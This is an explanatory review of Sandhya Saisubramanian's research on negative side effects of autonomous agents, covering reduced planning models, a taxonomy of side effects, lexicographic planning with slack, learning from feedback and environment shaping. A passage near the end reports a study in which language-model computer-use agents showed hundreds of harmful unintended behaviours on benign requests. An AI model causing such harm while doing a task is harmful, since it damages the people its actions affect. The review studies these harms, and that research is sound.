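# Sandhya Saisubramanian's research on avoiding negative side effects of autonomous systems

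## From simplified planning models to a definition of side effects, 2014 to 2020

Sandhya Saisubramanian, an assistant professor of computer science at Oregon State University, studies the negative side effects of autonomous systems. These are undesired effects that an agent (any system that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal) causes in addition to the intended ones, and that are missing from the model it uses to plan. An agent can therefore do harm while performing its task correctly. A typical example is a self-driving car that takes the fastest route through a row of puddles and drenches the people on the sidewalk. The term comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), in which Dario Amodei and colleagues listed avoiding negative side effects among five research problems for the field.

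The earliest papers on Saisubramanian's publication list at Oregon State University are about public services. One from 2014 uses game theory to plan traffic patrols, and one from 2015 is about emergency medical systems. She then did a doctorate at the University of Massachusetts Amherst with Shlomo Zilberstein, who works on planning under uncertainty and with limited computing power. She finished in September 2021 with a dissertation called *Reliable Decision-Making with Imprecise Models* and started at Oregon State that December, according to the biography for her talk *In Pursuit of Reliable Autonomy in the Open World*.

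Oregon State University's profile of Saisubramanian lists two awards for papers. The artificial intelligence conference IJCAI gave her a Distinguished Paper Award in 2020 for a method of reducing side effects without much loss in task performance. The Reinforcement Learning Conference (RLC) gave an Outstanding Paper Award in 2025 to WOFOSTGym, a crop simulator for learning how to manage farmland, which she wrote with William Solow and Alan Fern. That paper is not about side effects, and TalkRL (2025), a podcast that interviewed the winners, lists it under applications of reinforcement learning. She also received a CAREER award from the US National Science Foundation in 2026.

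### What a planning model contains

Nearly all of this research uses the Markov decision process, or MDP, a model of step-by-step decisions. Take a robot that has to push a box across a room with a rug in the middle. Its MDP has four parts:

- states, one for each combination of the robot's position and the box's position;
- actions, such as pushing north, south, east or west;
- transition probabilities: a push east might move the box one square with probability 0.9, while with probability 0.1 the robot slips and the box stays put;
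- rewards or costs, say one unit of cost per push until the box reaches the far wall.

A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state. When the MDP has a start and a goal, planning means finding the policy with the lowest expected cost of getting from one to the other. Two equations describe that optimum:

V\*(s) = min over a of Q\*(s, a)

Q\*(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) V\*(s′), summed over the possible next states s′

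C is the cost of action a in state s, and T is the probability that the action leads to s′. V\* is the expected cost of reaching the goal from s under the best policy, and Q\* is that cost if the agent takes action a first and acts optimally afterwards.

The state representation is the set of features that a state records. In this example, it contains two positions but not the rug. The planner treats rug and bare floor alike, so the lowest-cost policy drags the box straight across the rug and dirties it. Adding the rug to the state representation would not change this policy unless the model also added a cost for crossing the rug. A model can therefore omit a harm from its states or from its costs. It can also omit an event from its transitions, and Saisubramanian's doctoral work began with planners designed to do this.

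### Reduced models

Reduced models are meant to make planning faster. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables, so ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 states and thirty give more than a billion. A reduced model keeps only some of the outcomes of each action and rescales their probabilities so that they again sum to one. For the box robot, a planner might drop the slip and treat every push as certain to succeed. It then has fewer states to consider, because it also ignores everything that could have followed a slip. Ten steps of a policy can unfold in up to 1,024 ways if every action has two outcomes, but in only one way if every action has a single outcome.

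Keeping exactly one outcome per action is called determinization. It became popular after FF-Replan, a planner that uses it, won the 2004 international probabilistic planning competition, a success that Pineda and Zilberstein call surprising in *Probabilistic Planning with Reduced Models* (2019). Their earlier paper, *Planning Under Uncertainty Using Reduced Models* (2014), had already generalized the idea. In it, one setting controls how many primary outcomes per action a planner accounts for in full, and another controls how many occurrences of the remaining, exceptional outcomes it prepares for in advance. Determinization is the special case with one primary outcome and no exceptions.

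Sooner or later, as the agent acts, an outcome left out of the reduced model occurs. The agent lands in a state for which its policy has no action, and it has to stop and plan again. The standard methods assumed that it could do this anywhere. *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2019) gives the example of a robot on a sidewalk beside a street. The robot slides into the street with probability 0.1 at high speed and 0.02 at low speed. If the reduced model ignores sliding, the robot will sometimes have to stop in traffic to make a new plan.

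The omission also distorts the choice of speed. Suppose a fast step costs 1 and a slow step costs 2, and the rest of the trip costs 10 from the sidewalk and 60 from the street. In the full model, the fast step has an expected total cost of 1 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 60 = 16, and the slow step has 2 + 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 60 = 13, so the slow step is better. If the model omits the slide, the totals are 11 and 12, so the planner picks the fast step.

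Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Shenoy (2018), in *Planning Using a Portfolio of Reduced Models*, proposed a remedy for each of these troubles. For the distorted choice they adjust the costs. The new cost of an action is its true value minus the value that the reduced model already counts:

C′(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − Σ T′(s, a, s′) V\*(s′), summed over the kept outcomes only

T′ stands for the rescaled probabilities. In the sidewalk example, the fast step now costs 16 − 10 = 6 and the slow one 13 − 10 = 3, so the totals return to 16 and 13 and the planner again chooses the slow step. However, the formula requires Q\* and V\*, which come from solving the original problem, and the reduction was meant to avoid that. The researchers therefore solve small sample problems exactly, learn from them how the costs depend on features of the state, and use the learned costs in the large problem.

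Adjusted costs still leave the robot without a plan if it does slide. The other remedy, the portfolio, keeps more outcomes in some places than in others. Earlier reduced models used the same rule everywhere for choosing which outcomes to keep, called an "outcome selection principle". A portfolio holds several of these rules, and a "model selector" assigns one to every pair of state and action. A robot can use a crude model to cross an open hall but may need the full one in a narrow corridor. The simplest version, the 0/1 reduced model, keeps either one outcome or all of them. Finding a good assignment can take more computation than solving the reduced model itself, so in practice the selector has to use heuristics. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein's *Adaptive Outcome Selection for Planning With Reduced Models*, presented at the robotics conference IROS in 2019, continued this work.

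Their 2019 workshop paper supplied one such heuristic, which linked the work to AI safety. A person marks certain features of states as unsafe for replanning, such as being in the street. The negative side effects of a reduced model are the marked states that an action can lead to but the model leaves out. The method adds detail in the states that lead to marked ones, because adding it in the marked states themselves would be too late. It generates small samples of the problem by random walks, uses them to estimate how likely each state is to lead to a marked one, and applies the full model wherever the estimate is 0.25 or more. Everywhere else it keeps only the most likely outcome.

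One test simulated an electric car, parked at work, that decides when to charge and when to sell power back to the grid without knowing exactly when its owner will leave. The charging records came from a university campus. With the first of four reward functions, a car using the model that always keeps the most likely outcome encountered an average of 12.91 risky states for which it had no planned action. The average was 7.16 with a model that keeps two outcomes per action, and zero with the 0/1 model. The 0/1 model's policy also cost only 7 percent more than the optimum, compared with 28 and 48 percent for the other two.

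Saisubramanian and Zilberstein write that the method achieves this without affecting the run time. That is generous for this case, because the 0/1 model saved 21 percent of the full model's planning time, while determinization saved 31 percent. On the racetrack and sailing benchmarks, the 0/1 model kept nearly all of the savings. However, the two-outcome model had fewer side effects on two racetracks, including one where it had 11.58 against the 0/1 model's 17.00, so the heuristic evidently misses some of the states that matter.

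Her doctoral proposal of the same year, *Adaptive Modeling for Risk-Aware Decision Making* (Saisubramanian, 2019), framed this as risk-aware planning. It defines a risk-aware model as one that fully accounts for a known set of risks, and proposes to adapt the level of detail so that such models stay computable. The risks are known because all of this work assumes a complete model in which somebody has marked the dangers. The only question is how much of that model the planner can use with the computation available. This assumption doesn't hold for the robot that dirties the rug, which has no fuller model to use.

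### The survey

That harder situation is the subject of the survey that Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, first posted in August 2020. Ece Kamar is at Microsoft Research. *AI Magazine* carried a revised version in its winter 2022 edition. (A 2022 journal paper by the same three people, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, has a confusingly similar title but presents two methods with experiments.)

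The survey defines negative side effects as undesired effects that occur in addition to the intended ones when an agent operates in the open world, outside the conditions its designers controlled. It excludes system failures and deliberate attacks and focuses on effects that people discover only after deployment. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal feces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house. In South Korea, another sucked in the hair of a woman asleep on the floor.

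Saisubramanian and colleagues give three reasons why an agent may have no prior knowledge of such effects. First, side effects are hard to identify in advance, so designers often cannot include them in the model. Second, the agent's deployment environment may differ from the one where it was trained and tested (distributional shift). For example, the problem with hair was discovered only after the vacuum cleaners went on sale in Asia. Third, many side effects violate users' preferences, which vary between people and cultures and are difficult to encode precisely.

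The 2019 workshop paper sorted side effects by four properties. The survey added frequency, stochasticity and exclusivity, for a total of seven. Most of the examples below come from the survey.

| Property | Possible values | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Severity | Mild to safety-critical | Splashing pedestrians is somewhere in the middle; failing to detect a construction worker's hand signals is safety-critical |
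| Reversibility | Reversible or irreversible | Repainting removes marks on a wall; a broken vase stays broken |
| Avoidability | Avoidable or unavoidable | If every road to the destination has puddles, the car cannot avoid them |
| Frequency | Common or rare | A box-pushing robot dirties the rug often if rug covers most of the floor |
| Stochasticity | Deterministic or probabilistic | A robot that slips while pushing a box may scratch the wall only 20 percent of the time |
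| Observability | Full, partial or unobserved | A robot may detect the scratch it made and still have no information that scratches are bad |
| Exclusivity | Prevents the task or does not | A dirty rug does not stop the box from arriving; a car that halts for birds does not arrive |

The properties determine which remedies can work. If a side effect is avoidable, the agent needs to find a policy that avoids it. If it is unavoidable, someone has to decide how much task performance the agent may give up to reduce it. Observability affects what the agent needs to know in order to learn. When a person judges what is harmful, the agent may only need to detect the conditions that trigger the harm, but an agent that must recognize harms by itself needs much broader knowledge of the world.

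The survey uses the same properties to compare ten existing works. These include Saisubramanian's own lexicographic method, which puts the task first and side effects second, and impact regularizers, which penalize an agent for changing the world too much. The survey also covers environment shaping, in which people alter the surroundings instead of the agent. Eight of the ten works address deterministic side effects, and the other two do not distinguish between deterministic and probabilistic ones. None of the ten was designed specifically for harms that occur only some of the time, although something as ordinary as a robot slipping can cause them.

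Researchers were also testing their methods mostly on toy problems, typically small grids of squares. To provide more realistic examples, Saisubramanian and her coauthors set up a public repository of real cases from news articles and research papers, which Oregon State University's *Negative Side Effects* page now describes. Each entry records the setting, the side effect, the place and the date. Outsiders can submit cases through an online form, and the team reviews each one before adding it. Researchers can use the collection to confirm that a kind of harm exists and to check whether a method's assumptions fit it, but not to estimate how common the harm is, because newspapers report a vacuum cleaner that sucks up someone's hair and ignore one that scuffs a skirting board every day.

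### Two positions

The survey also distinguishes side effects from value misalignment, in which an agent's objective does not match human values. Saisubramanian and colleagues accept that misaligned systems are more likely to produce side effects, but argue that a side effect does not prove misalignment. Their example is from Boston, where self-driving cars stopped for seagulls that stood in the street and would not move. The cars' objective of avoiding obstacles matched what passengers want, but the cars lacked the knowledge that edging forward startles birds into leaving. The developers later added that knowledge without changing the objective.

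The car stuck behind a gull illustrates an aligned objective well, but it is a rather poor example of a side effect because the car is failing at its task. It counts as one only because the taxonomy includes effects that prevent the task from being completed. The puddle is a much clearer side effect, but it is harder to argue that the objective there is aligned. The car minimizes travel time and gives no weight to keeping pedestrians dry. One can describe this as missing knowledge or, equally, as an objective that omits something people value, which is close to what alignment researchers mean by misalignment. The survey's third reason, violated preferences, is similarly ambiguous.

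So the claim seems right when the agent lacks a fact about how the world works, but mostly a matter of vocabulary when it lacks a preference. Another argument in the paper is that users may knowingly accept a system whose side effects are unavoidable, in which case nothing is misaligned. That works for the owner of a noisy vacuum cleaner, but less well for the pedestrian, who did not accept the side effects.

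Saisubramanian and her colleagues also call harms that are significant but not catastrophic "equally important". These harms happen more often than catastrophes and get overlooked, especially when the only fix is to withdraw the product and build a new version. Discussions of side effects tend to highlight catastrophes, they observe, even though developers generally design and test for catastrophic failures before deployment.

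The evidence for this is thin. The survey calls it a conjecture that many side effects are of middling severity, and no count of incidents supports it. The assumption that testing catches the worst failures also fits poorly with the survey's example of a car that misses a construction worker's signals. Better support came from a questionnaire study that Saisubramanian presented in *Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2021), with 183 valid responses for each of two products, a vacuum cleaner and a self-driving car. Respondents would tolerate mild to moderate side effects but wanted as few as possible, and some said they would trust the system less if it did not adapt over time. These answers are a reason to work on everyday harms, but they don't show how to divide the effort between those harms and rare disasters.

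## Learning what to avoid while protecting the task, 2020 to 2022

A robot whose model has no penalty for crossing the rug must learn to avoid it from another source, most obviously the person who cleans the rug. In *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020) developed a way for an agent already in use to learn from that person while keeping its original model. The paper won the IJCAI award. They outlined the idea the same year in *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models* (2020), and gave the fullest account in the first half of their journal paper, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (2022).

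The method has three steps:

1. The agent collects data on the harm its actions do, either from a person or by trying actions out.
2. It fits a penalty function to the data, which predicts how bad an action would be in states that nobody has commented on. The researchers used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, but any regression method would do.
3. It plans again, with the penalty as a second objective beside the original task.

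The states, actions, transitions and task rewards do not change. Saisubramanian and colleagues see this as a large practical advantage, because redesigning a deployed product's reward function requires evaluating the product again, possibly after taking it out of service.

The method covers only side effects that are Markovian, meaning they appear immediately after a single action in a state, and that occur every time the agent takes that action there. It excludes dirt that shows on a rug only after the third crossing, because the penalty depends on a sequence of actions and cannot be split into a sum of penalties for each one. It also excludes safety-critical harms and harms that stop the agent from finishing its task.

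### Why the task comes first

The planner uses a lexicographic ordering of objectives. Under a strict ordering, the second objective matters only when plans tie on the first, so the box robot would go around the rug only if that route were exactly as short as the one across it. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, developed the underlying model for a semi-autonomous car whose driver wants a short trip but also little manual driving. To relax the strict ordering, they added slack, an amount of the first objective that the planner may give up to improve the second.

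Saisubramanian and colleagues give three reasons for ranking the objectives instead of adding them up with weights. First, they focus on products whose users put the task first. Second, the two objectives may come in different units, such as the time it takes to push a box and the price of cleaning a rug. Third, weights need careful tuning, and even then they may not guarantee how well the agent will do its task.

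The last reason is the strongest. An owner can set a limit of two extra minutes far more easily than say how many minutes avoiding a stain is worth. The limit also holds no matter how wrong the learned penalty function is, because the limit depends only on the task model.

The drawback is that the planner will use all of the slack for even a small reduction in side effects. In the researchers' example, an agent can avoid every side effect with a slack of 50 percent of its task value, or accept an expected penalty of three with a slack of 25 percent. Many users would prefer the second option, but an agent given the larger slack will use all of it.

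The right ranking also depends on the type of side effect. Saisubramanian and colleagues concede in their survey that putting the task first is unsuitable for safety-critical side effects. Other work on ranked objectives often puts safety first. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025), which derives such rankings from axioms about preferences, illustrates them with an agent that gives up a high reward for more safety. The ranking can also change with context, as in the 2015 model, where it can depend on whether the driver is tired, and in *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2025).

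### How much slack

A user can set the slack, but the researchers also give an algorithm for the smallest slack that lets the agent avoid side effects altogether. It solves the task twice from the start state s₀, first with all actions available and then with every harmful action disabled. The slack δ is the difference between the two values:

δ = |V\*(s₀) − V̂\*(s₀)|

If the agent cannot complete the task without harmful actions, the algorithm returns an infinite slack. The side effect is then unavoidable, and a person has to choose the slack. The proof that δ is the minimum slack assumes the agent knows exactly which actions do harm. In practice the agent has only its learned penalty function, and if that function wrongly penalizes the only doorway to the goal, the slack is again infinite.

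Suppose the box robot can take a corridor of 10 steps over the rug or one of 12 steps around it, at a cost of 1 per step. With the paper's discount factor γ of 0.95, each step counts 0.95 times as much as the one before, so n steps cost (1 − 0.95ⁿ)/0.05 in total. The short corridor costs 8.03 and the long one 9.19. The slack is 1.17 (from the unrounded costs), which should be just enough to allow the detour.

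However, the journal paper also adopts a rule from the 2015 model that turns the slack into a limit for each state. The planner keeps only the actions whose task value lies within η of the best one, where

η = (1 − γ)δ

Here η is 0.05 × 1.17, or about 0.06. At the fork, the first step toward the long corridor is worse than the alternative by the full 1.17, so the planner discards it and the robot drags the box across the rug. Neither paper includes this calculation, but it follows directly from their formulas.

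Wray and colleagues chose the factor 1 − γ to guard against the worst case. An agent that lost η at every step forever would lose η + γη + γ²η + … = η/(1 − γ) = δ in total. They call this a strong bound and note that users can relax it in practice. Raising η to 1.17 allows the detour, but it also allows the robot to push against a bare wall at every step, because each wasted step loses at most 0.95. Pushing against a wall dirties nothing, so minimizing side effects gives the planner no reason to stop.

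Miura, Wray and Zilberstein (2022), in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*, confirm that limits on each state exclude too many actions. The resulting policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best one, a result they credit to a 2015 paper by Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein. They apply the slack once, to the expected total cost from the start state. The detour then costs 1.17 more than the optimum, and the slack allows 1.17, so the planner accepts it. With half that slack, the best policy would be to flip a coin and go around the rug half the time. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also defines slack on the value of a whole policy.

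It is unclear which version Saisubramanian's experiments used, because the journal paper describes the solver only as a lexicographic variant of the search algorithm LAO\*. The code probably applied slack more generously than the literal rule. Side effects fell as the slack grew, which would be hard to achieve with that rule.

### What each kind of feedback reveals

The penalty function can only be as good as the data behind it. The researchers compared six sources:

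| Source | What the agent receives | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random queries | The exact penalty for randomly chosen actions in randomly chosen states | Few people can put an exact number on a harm |
| Strict approval | A "no" to any randomly chosen action with a side effect | A splash on an empty street looks as bad as a drenched pedestrian |
| Lenient approval | A "no" only to actions with severe side effects | Mild side effects look harmless |
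| Corrections | A person watches a run, stops the agent at a bad action and names an acceptable one | All other actions in that state count as harmful, even good ones |
| Demonstrations | A person performs the whole task, and the agent treats each of its own actions that differs as harmful | Harmless differences count as harm, and unvisited states yield no data |
| Exploration | The penalty for each action that the agent tries | The data come mostly from around the agent's usual route |

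Only random queries and exploration give the agent the actual penalties. With the other four methods, the agent assigns zero to acceptable actions and one fixed penalty to the rest. The researchers set that penalty to the largest in the problem. An agent learning from demonstrations can therefore penalize harmless actions just because the person didn't choose them. If a person happens to take the left aisle, a robot that would have taken an equally harmless right aisle learns to treat the right one as harmful.

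The formats also differ in how much work they take. Corrections, approval and random queries require constant human oversight, and people may find it hard to approve or reject an action without seeing what the agent is doing overall. Demonstrations take less effort because a person only has to perform the task a limited number of times. Exploration needs no supervisor, but the agent may cause the damage it is supposed to learn about. The researchers suggest exploring in a simulator instead, but a designer then has to program the penalties into it, which requires already knowing about the side effect.

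### The experiments

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested all of this in simulation, with a program standing in for the human. The two tasks were pushing a box over different surfaces and driving past puddles, each with five layouts on a 15 × 15 grid. In the driving task, a fast move cost 1 and a slow move cost 2, but only fast moves splashed. Severe side effects had a penalty of 10 and mild ones 5. The results are averages over 100 trials.

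Corrections needed the fewest samples. Random queries and strict approval reduced the penalties considerably with 500 samples, while lenient approval did less well because it gave no information about mild harms. Demonstrations were better than no feedback but did not reliably minimize side effects, even when the agent received more. Exploration worked with a reasonable number of episodes, although it covered the smallest part of the grid. According to the researchers, it worked because the squares near the usual route are often the ones the agent has to cross anyway.

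They tested unavoidable side effects only in box pushing, since a car can always slow down. They set the slack at 15 percent of the expected task cost because the slacks the algorithm computed for avoidable cases were usually within that range. Strict approval did worse here because the agent has to choose the least harmful route when every route does some harm, and strict approval does not distinguish between them.

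In another test, the researchers varied the slack between 40 and 100 percent of the computed value. More slack tended to reduce side effects, and the cost of the task changed little. This result is encouraging, but it depends on how long the detours were in these grids.

The learning problem was easier than the number of samples suggests. In box pushing, the random forest received two features, whether the robot was pushing the box and which of three surfaces it was on, for a total of six combinations. In driving, speed, puddles and pedestrians gave eight combinations. The agent was given the features that determine the harm and only had to learn which combinations were bad. The 2020 outline explicitly assumes that side effects correlate with features the agent already records.

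The researchers then removed those features, and the method largely failed. Without the surface type, the agent gets contradictory reports about pushing the box, some with a penalty and some without. Suppose a fifth of the reports have a penalty of 10. The forest then predicts a penalty of about 2 for every push, on rug or bare floor. The agent can reduce the predicted penalty only by pushing less, so it again prefers the shortest route, straight across the rug. More feedback would only make the agent more certain of that average. The researchers discuss environment shaping, in which a person changes the surroundings instead, partly to address this problem.

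### Impact regularizers

The main rival approach, the impact regularizer, asks nothing of the user. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write it as

R(s) = R_spec(s) − λ · d(s, b)

R_spec is the reward the designer wrote. The baseline b is a comparison state, often the one that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. The function d measures how far the actual state deviates from b, and λ sets the weight given to that deviation.

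*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, measures the deviation by how many states the agent can no longer reach. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, uses the average change in how well the agent could pursue a set of auxiliary goals. Relative reachability penalizes breaking a vase because no action can make it whole again, while attainable utility preservation penalizes it if some auxiliary goal needs the vase.

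So Saisubramanian's method needs a person who recognizes the harm and reports it, while a regularizer needs a model that can predict what would have happened otherwise. It also needs good choices of b, d and λ, and Lindner and colleagues show how each can go wrong:

- An agent earns its reward by lifting a vase off a conveyor belt. It then puts the vase back, because the vase would have fallen off if the agent had done nothing.
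- A chemical plant that minimizes the mass of its waste may choose a reaction that produces little waste, most of it toxic.
- A designer who lowers λ step by step may jump straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does harm.

Saisubramanian and her coauthors add that relative reachability is hard to apply beyond small grids, which its developers acknowledge, and that both measures need a state representation that records the relevant changes. The second objection applies equally to her own method, which failed when the state left out the rug. They also write that earlier methods assume some prior knowledge of what causes side effects. That describes attainable utility poorly, since Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that even randomly generated auxiliary goals led to cautious and effective behavior. A fairer complaint is that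 regularizers don't account for what people want and may therefore penalize good changes along with bad ones.

The journal paper's experimental comparison provides little evidence about regularizers. The researchers explain that they could not test relative reachability directly because its assumptions did not hold in their setting. Their adapted version reduces the task reward by a weighted deviation, which it computes from side effects learned through random queries. This version no longer measures reachability and is close to an ordinary weighted sum. It did poorly regardless of the number of queries, but much better with a perfect model of the side effects, sometimes nearly as well as an agent that knew all of them in advance.

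That is some evidence for ranking over weighting when the learned penalties are imperfect, but the result is puzzling. The researchers set the weight at 0.8, so one severe side effect counted as much as eight steps, and a weighted sum should often accept a short detour to avoid one. They do not explain why the weighted sum failed.

The best argument for regularizers is that they can work before anyone has reported a harm, whereas feedback about a broken vase usually comes after it breaks. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* argues that surroundings are already fairly good by human standards, so a random change is more likely to be very bad than very good. It adds that side effects may be more similar across tasks than the tasks themselves. For example, a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. A general penalty could therefore serve many agents, while Saisubramanian's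 agent starts with no knowledge of side effects.

The two approaches could work together. Lindner and colleagues suggest that an agent could ask the designer for feedback when the regularization penalty is high. This would focus the questions on large changes and let a person decide whether those changes are bad. This method would not help with changes that the state representation leaves out.

### Effects on other people

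In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), Krakovna and colleagues later proposed rewarding an agent for remaining able to do other tasks in the same place. But this reward doesn't discourage side effects that leave the agent's own abilities intact. A robot can push boxes over a dirty rug as well as over a clean one, and a car drives no worse after drenching a pedestrian. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others* (2021), Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues argue that agents need to consider effects on others explicitly. Their formulation generalizes the earlier auxiliary rewards, and they tested it with learning agents in grid worlds. In the rug example, the agent would have to preserve its owner's ability to enjoy a clean floor, so someone has to specify what the owner might want to do.

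In *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022), Toryn Klassen and colleagues define side effects by changes in the real world, much as Saisubramanian does, because an inaccurate model may fail to predict them. A planner that searches for a plan with few side effects will still miss any that its model leaves out. Feedback from outside the model can at least reveal that something is missing, even if the agent has no feature to represent it.

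Some researchers have recently looked for unintended harm in agents built on language models, which usually have no explicit MDP to extend with a penalty function. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) presents AutoElicit, a system that repeatedly rewords instructions to computer-using agents while keeping them realistic and harmless. It brought out hundreds of harmful unintended behaviors in agents including Claude 4.5 Opus and Operator. The agents were following ordinary requests, as the box robot does, with no attacker involved.

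*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) is closer to learning from disapproval. It compares ways of training small tool-using models on negative examples, which show actions they must not produce. In held-out tasks where the user's instruction didn't make clear which contact to use, none of the trained variants learned to ask. A "no" rules out one action without supplying a better one. That may also be part of why corrections, where the person names an acceptable action, needed so few samples in Saisubramanian's grids.

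## Changing the surroundings and asking users, 2021 to 2022

If a rug covers the whole floor, a robot cannot push a box without dirtying the rug, no matter how much feedback the robot gets. Feedback also doesn't help a robot whose model leaves out the type of floor. In either case, the owner could solve the problem by laying a protective sheet over the rug. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, turned this idea, called environment shaping, into a step-by-step procedure. Their paper is a three-page summary, and the second half of the 2022 journal paper gives the full account.

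People already change environments to suit machines. Saisubramanian and colleagues mention that Amazon covered skylights in its warehouses to reduce glare for its robots and turned air conditioning units to blow sideways. Those changes helped the robots do their work, whereas environment shaping is meant to reduce the harm robots cause while working.

Shaping can also address harms that build up over a sequence of actions, which the feedback method excluded. A person looks at whole runs and judges the result, so the agent never learns a penalty.

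### How the method works

The agent knows its task and nothing about its side effects. The person, whom the papers call the designer but who is usually the user, knows what counts as harm but has no access to the agent's model. They share only a map of the environment and some examples of what the agent does. Two limits apply: the agent's slack, measured against its performance in the original surroundings, and the person's tolerance, which is how much harm they will put up with. The person also has a fixed list of possible changes, each with a cost. The procedure then runs as follows:

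1. The agent plans for its task and shares several sample trajectories, meaning complete runs from start to goal. It doesn't share its whole policy because a policy for a large problem is hard to write down compactly.
2. The person works out the agent's policy from these runs and estimates the harm. If the harm is within their tolerance, the process ends.
3. Otherwise, the person picks the change with the greatest utility, which is the harm removed minus the cost of the change. If making no change scores best, the process ends.
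4. The person tentatively enters the change on the map, and the agent plans again. If it can no longer reach the goal within its slack, it returns no trajectories and the person undoes the change. If it can, it shares new runs and the person estimates the harm again.

The process repeats until it meets one of the stopping conditions or the list runs out, and the person keeps whichever arrangement had the least harm. In symbols, the utility of a change ω is

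U(ω) = [N(π, E) − N(π, E′)] − C(ω)

where N is the penalty for side effects, π is the agent's current policy, E is the present environment, E′ is the environment after the change, and C is the cost.

In the journal paper's box-pushing task, the penalty for harm is 5 for each square of rug the box crosses, so crossing all four squares of a four-square rug adds up to 20. Removing a rug carries a penalty of 0.4 per square, while a protective sheet or a barrier carries a penalty of 0.2.

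| Change | Harm removed | Cost | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lay a protective sheet | 20 | 0.8 | 19.2 |
| Remove the rug | 20 | 1.6 | 18.4 |
| Make no change | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The person chooses the sheet. A barrier four squares long would also cost 0.8 and keep the box off the rug, so it has the same utility as the sheet. However, the utility is calculated as if the agent will keep its current policy, and a barrier forces it to find another route, which may be too long or lead past a vase. The agent therefore has to plan again before anyone accepts the change.

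The cost per run also depends on how often the agent does the task, because the formula allows the person to spread the cost over many runs. If the rug covered 60 squares, removing it would cost 24, which is more than the harm of one crossing. Over ten runs, it would cost 2.4 per run and have a utility of 17.6.

### What the method guarantees

The journal paper defines three standards for shaping. It is *admissible* if the agent can still complete its task within its slack and the side effects are no worse than before. It is *proper* if it also brings the side effects within the person's tolerance. It is *robust* if the side effects stay within that tolerance under every policy that the slack allows. Moving the rug to a corner off the robot's route is admissible, but the robot could still dirty it by taking another route. Covering the rug is robust because the box doesn't touch it on any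 route.

The final arrangement is guaranteed to be admissible but may not be proper. It should never be worse than the original room, because the person can always go back to that. But every change on the list may be inadequate, or the only adequate one may be a greater burden than the harm it prevents.

Even the guarantee of admissibility depends on a correct estimate of the harm. The researchers point out that the person can reconstruct the full policy only if the sample runs cover every state the policy can reach. Suppose a robot slips and knocks over a vase in one run out of ten. A person who sees only harmless runs will leave the vase where it is, and this will happen about 59 percent of the time with five sample runs (0.9⁵) and 12 percent of the time with twenty.

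Some changes are also *policy-preserving*, meaning that the agent's plan stays the same. This is certain if the change affects only features that the agent's policy does not depend on. A robot whose model contains no rug will take the same route whether or not someone covers the rug, so it needs no slack and the person's prediction of its behavior remains correct. Leaving the rug out of the model made learning from feedback fail, but it helps here. The person may not know in advance which changes are policy-preserving, because that depends on a model they cannot see.

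### The experiments

The researchers tested shaping in simulation, again with box pushing and driving. In box pushing, the robot slid to the right with probability 0.1. Dirtying the rug or knocking over a vase carried a penalty of 5. The 24 possible changes included covering the rug, removing it, moving the vase to a corner and blocking off the area. The slack and the tolerance were both zero, so the robot had to do its task as well as before and cause no harm.

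The researchers needed at most five sample runs to find a policy-preserving change that prevented the side effects. They also tried a version that evaluates only three changes. It compares the changes on the list, drops the more expensive of any two that lead to similar rooms, and stops when three are left. This version performed about as well as the full search with half as many evaluations, for example three instead of six with 100 sample runs.

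Both numbers are small enough for a person to manage, but they are small because the list already contained good answers. Somebody had thought of the protective sheet beforehand, and coming up with such an idea may be the hardest part in a real home. Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that they take the list as given, and they leave finding useful changes automatically to future work.

In the harder driving task, a car crossed a 25 × 15 grid with potholes, and the task again penalized slow moves more than fast ones. Driving fast through a shallow pothole gave the passenger a bumpy ride, with a side-effect penalty of 2. Driving fast through a deep one could damage the car and had a penalty of 5. The paper describes twelve possible changes, six that lowered the speed limit somewhere and six that filled potholes. With a slack of 25 percent, the full search eliminated the side effects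 after ten sample runs. Limiting the search had not worsened the results in box pushing, but here the version with a budget of four changes reduced the side effects without ever eliminating them.

The researchers say that the car needs slack because it can avoid the harm only by slowing down or taking a longer route. Filling every pothole would also avoid the harm, without delaying the car, but the utility formula may explain their claim. It subtracts 2 for filling a pothole, which equals the penalty for driving through a shallow one, so the person gains nothing by filling it. It subtracts only 0.5 per pothole in the zone for lowering the speed limit, so the lower limit has a utility of 1.5 if the zone has one shallow pothole. The formula does not subtract the passenger's lost time, which matters only if it exceeds the slack. The method will therefore tend to choose slower traffic over road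 repairs, even where repairs would be better for everyone on the road.

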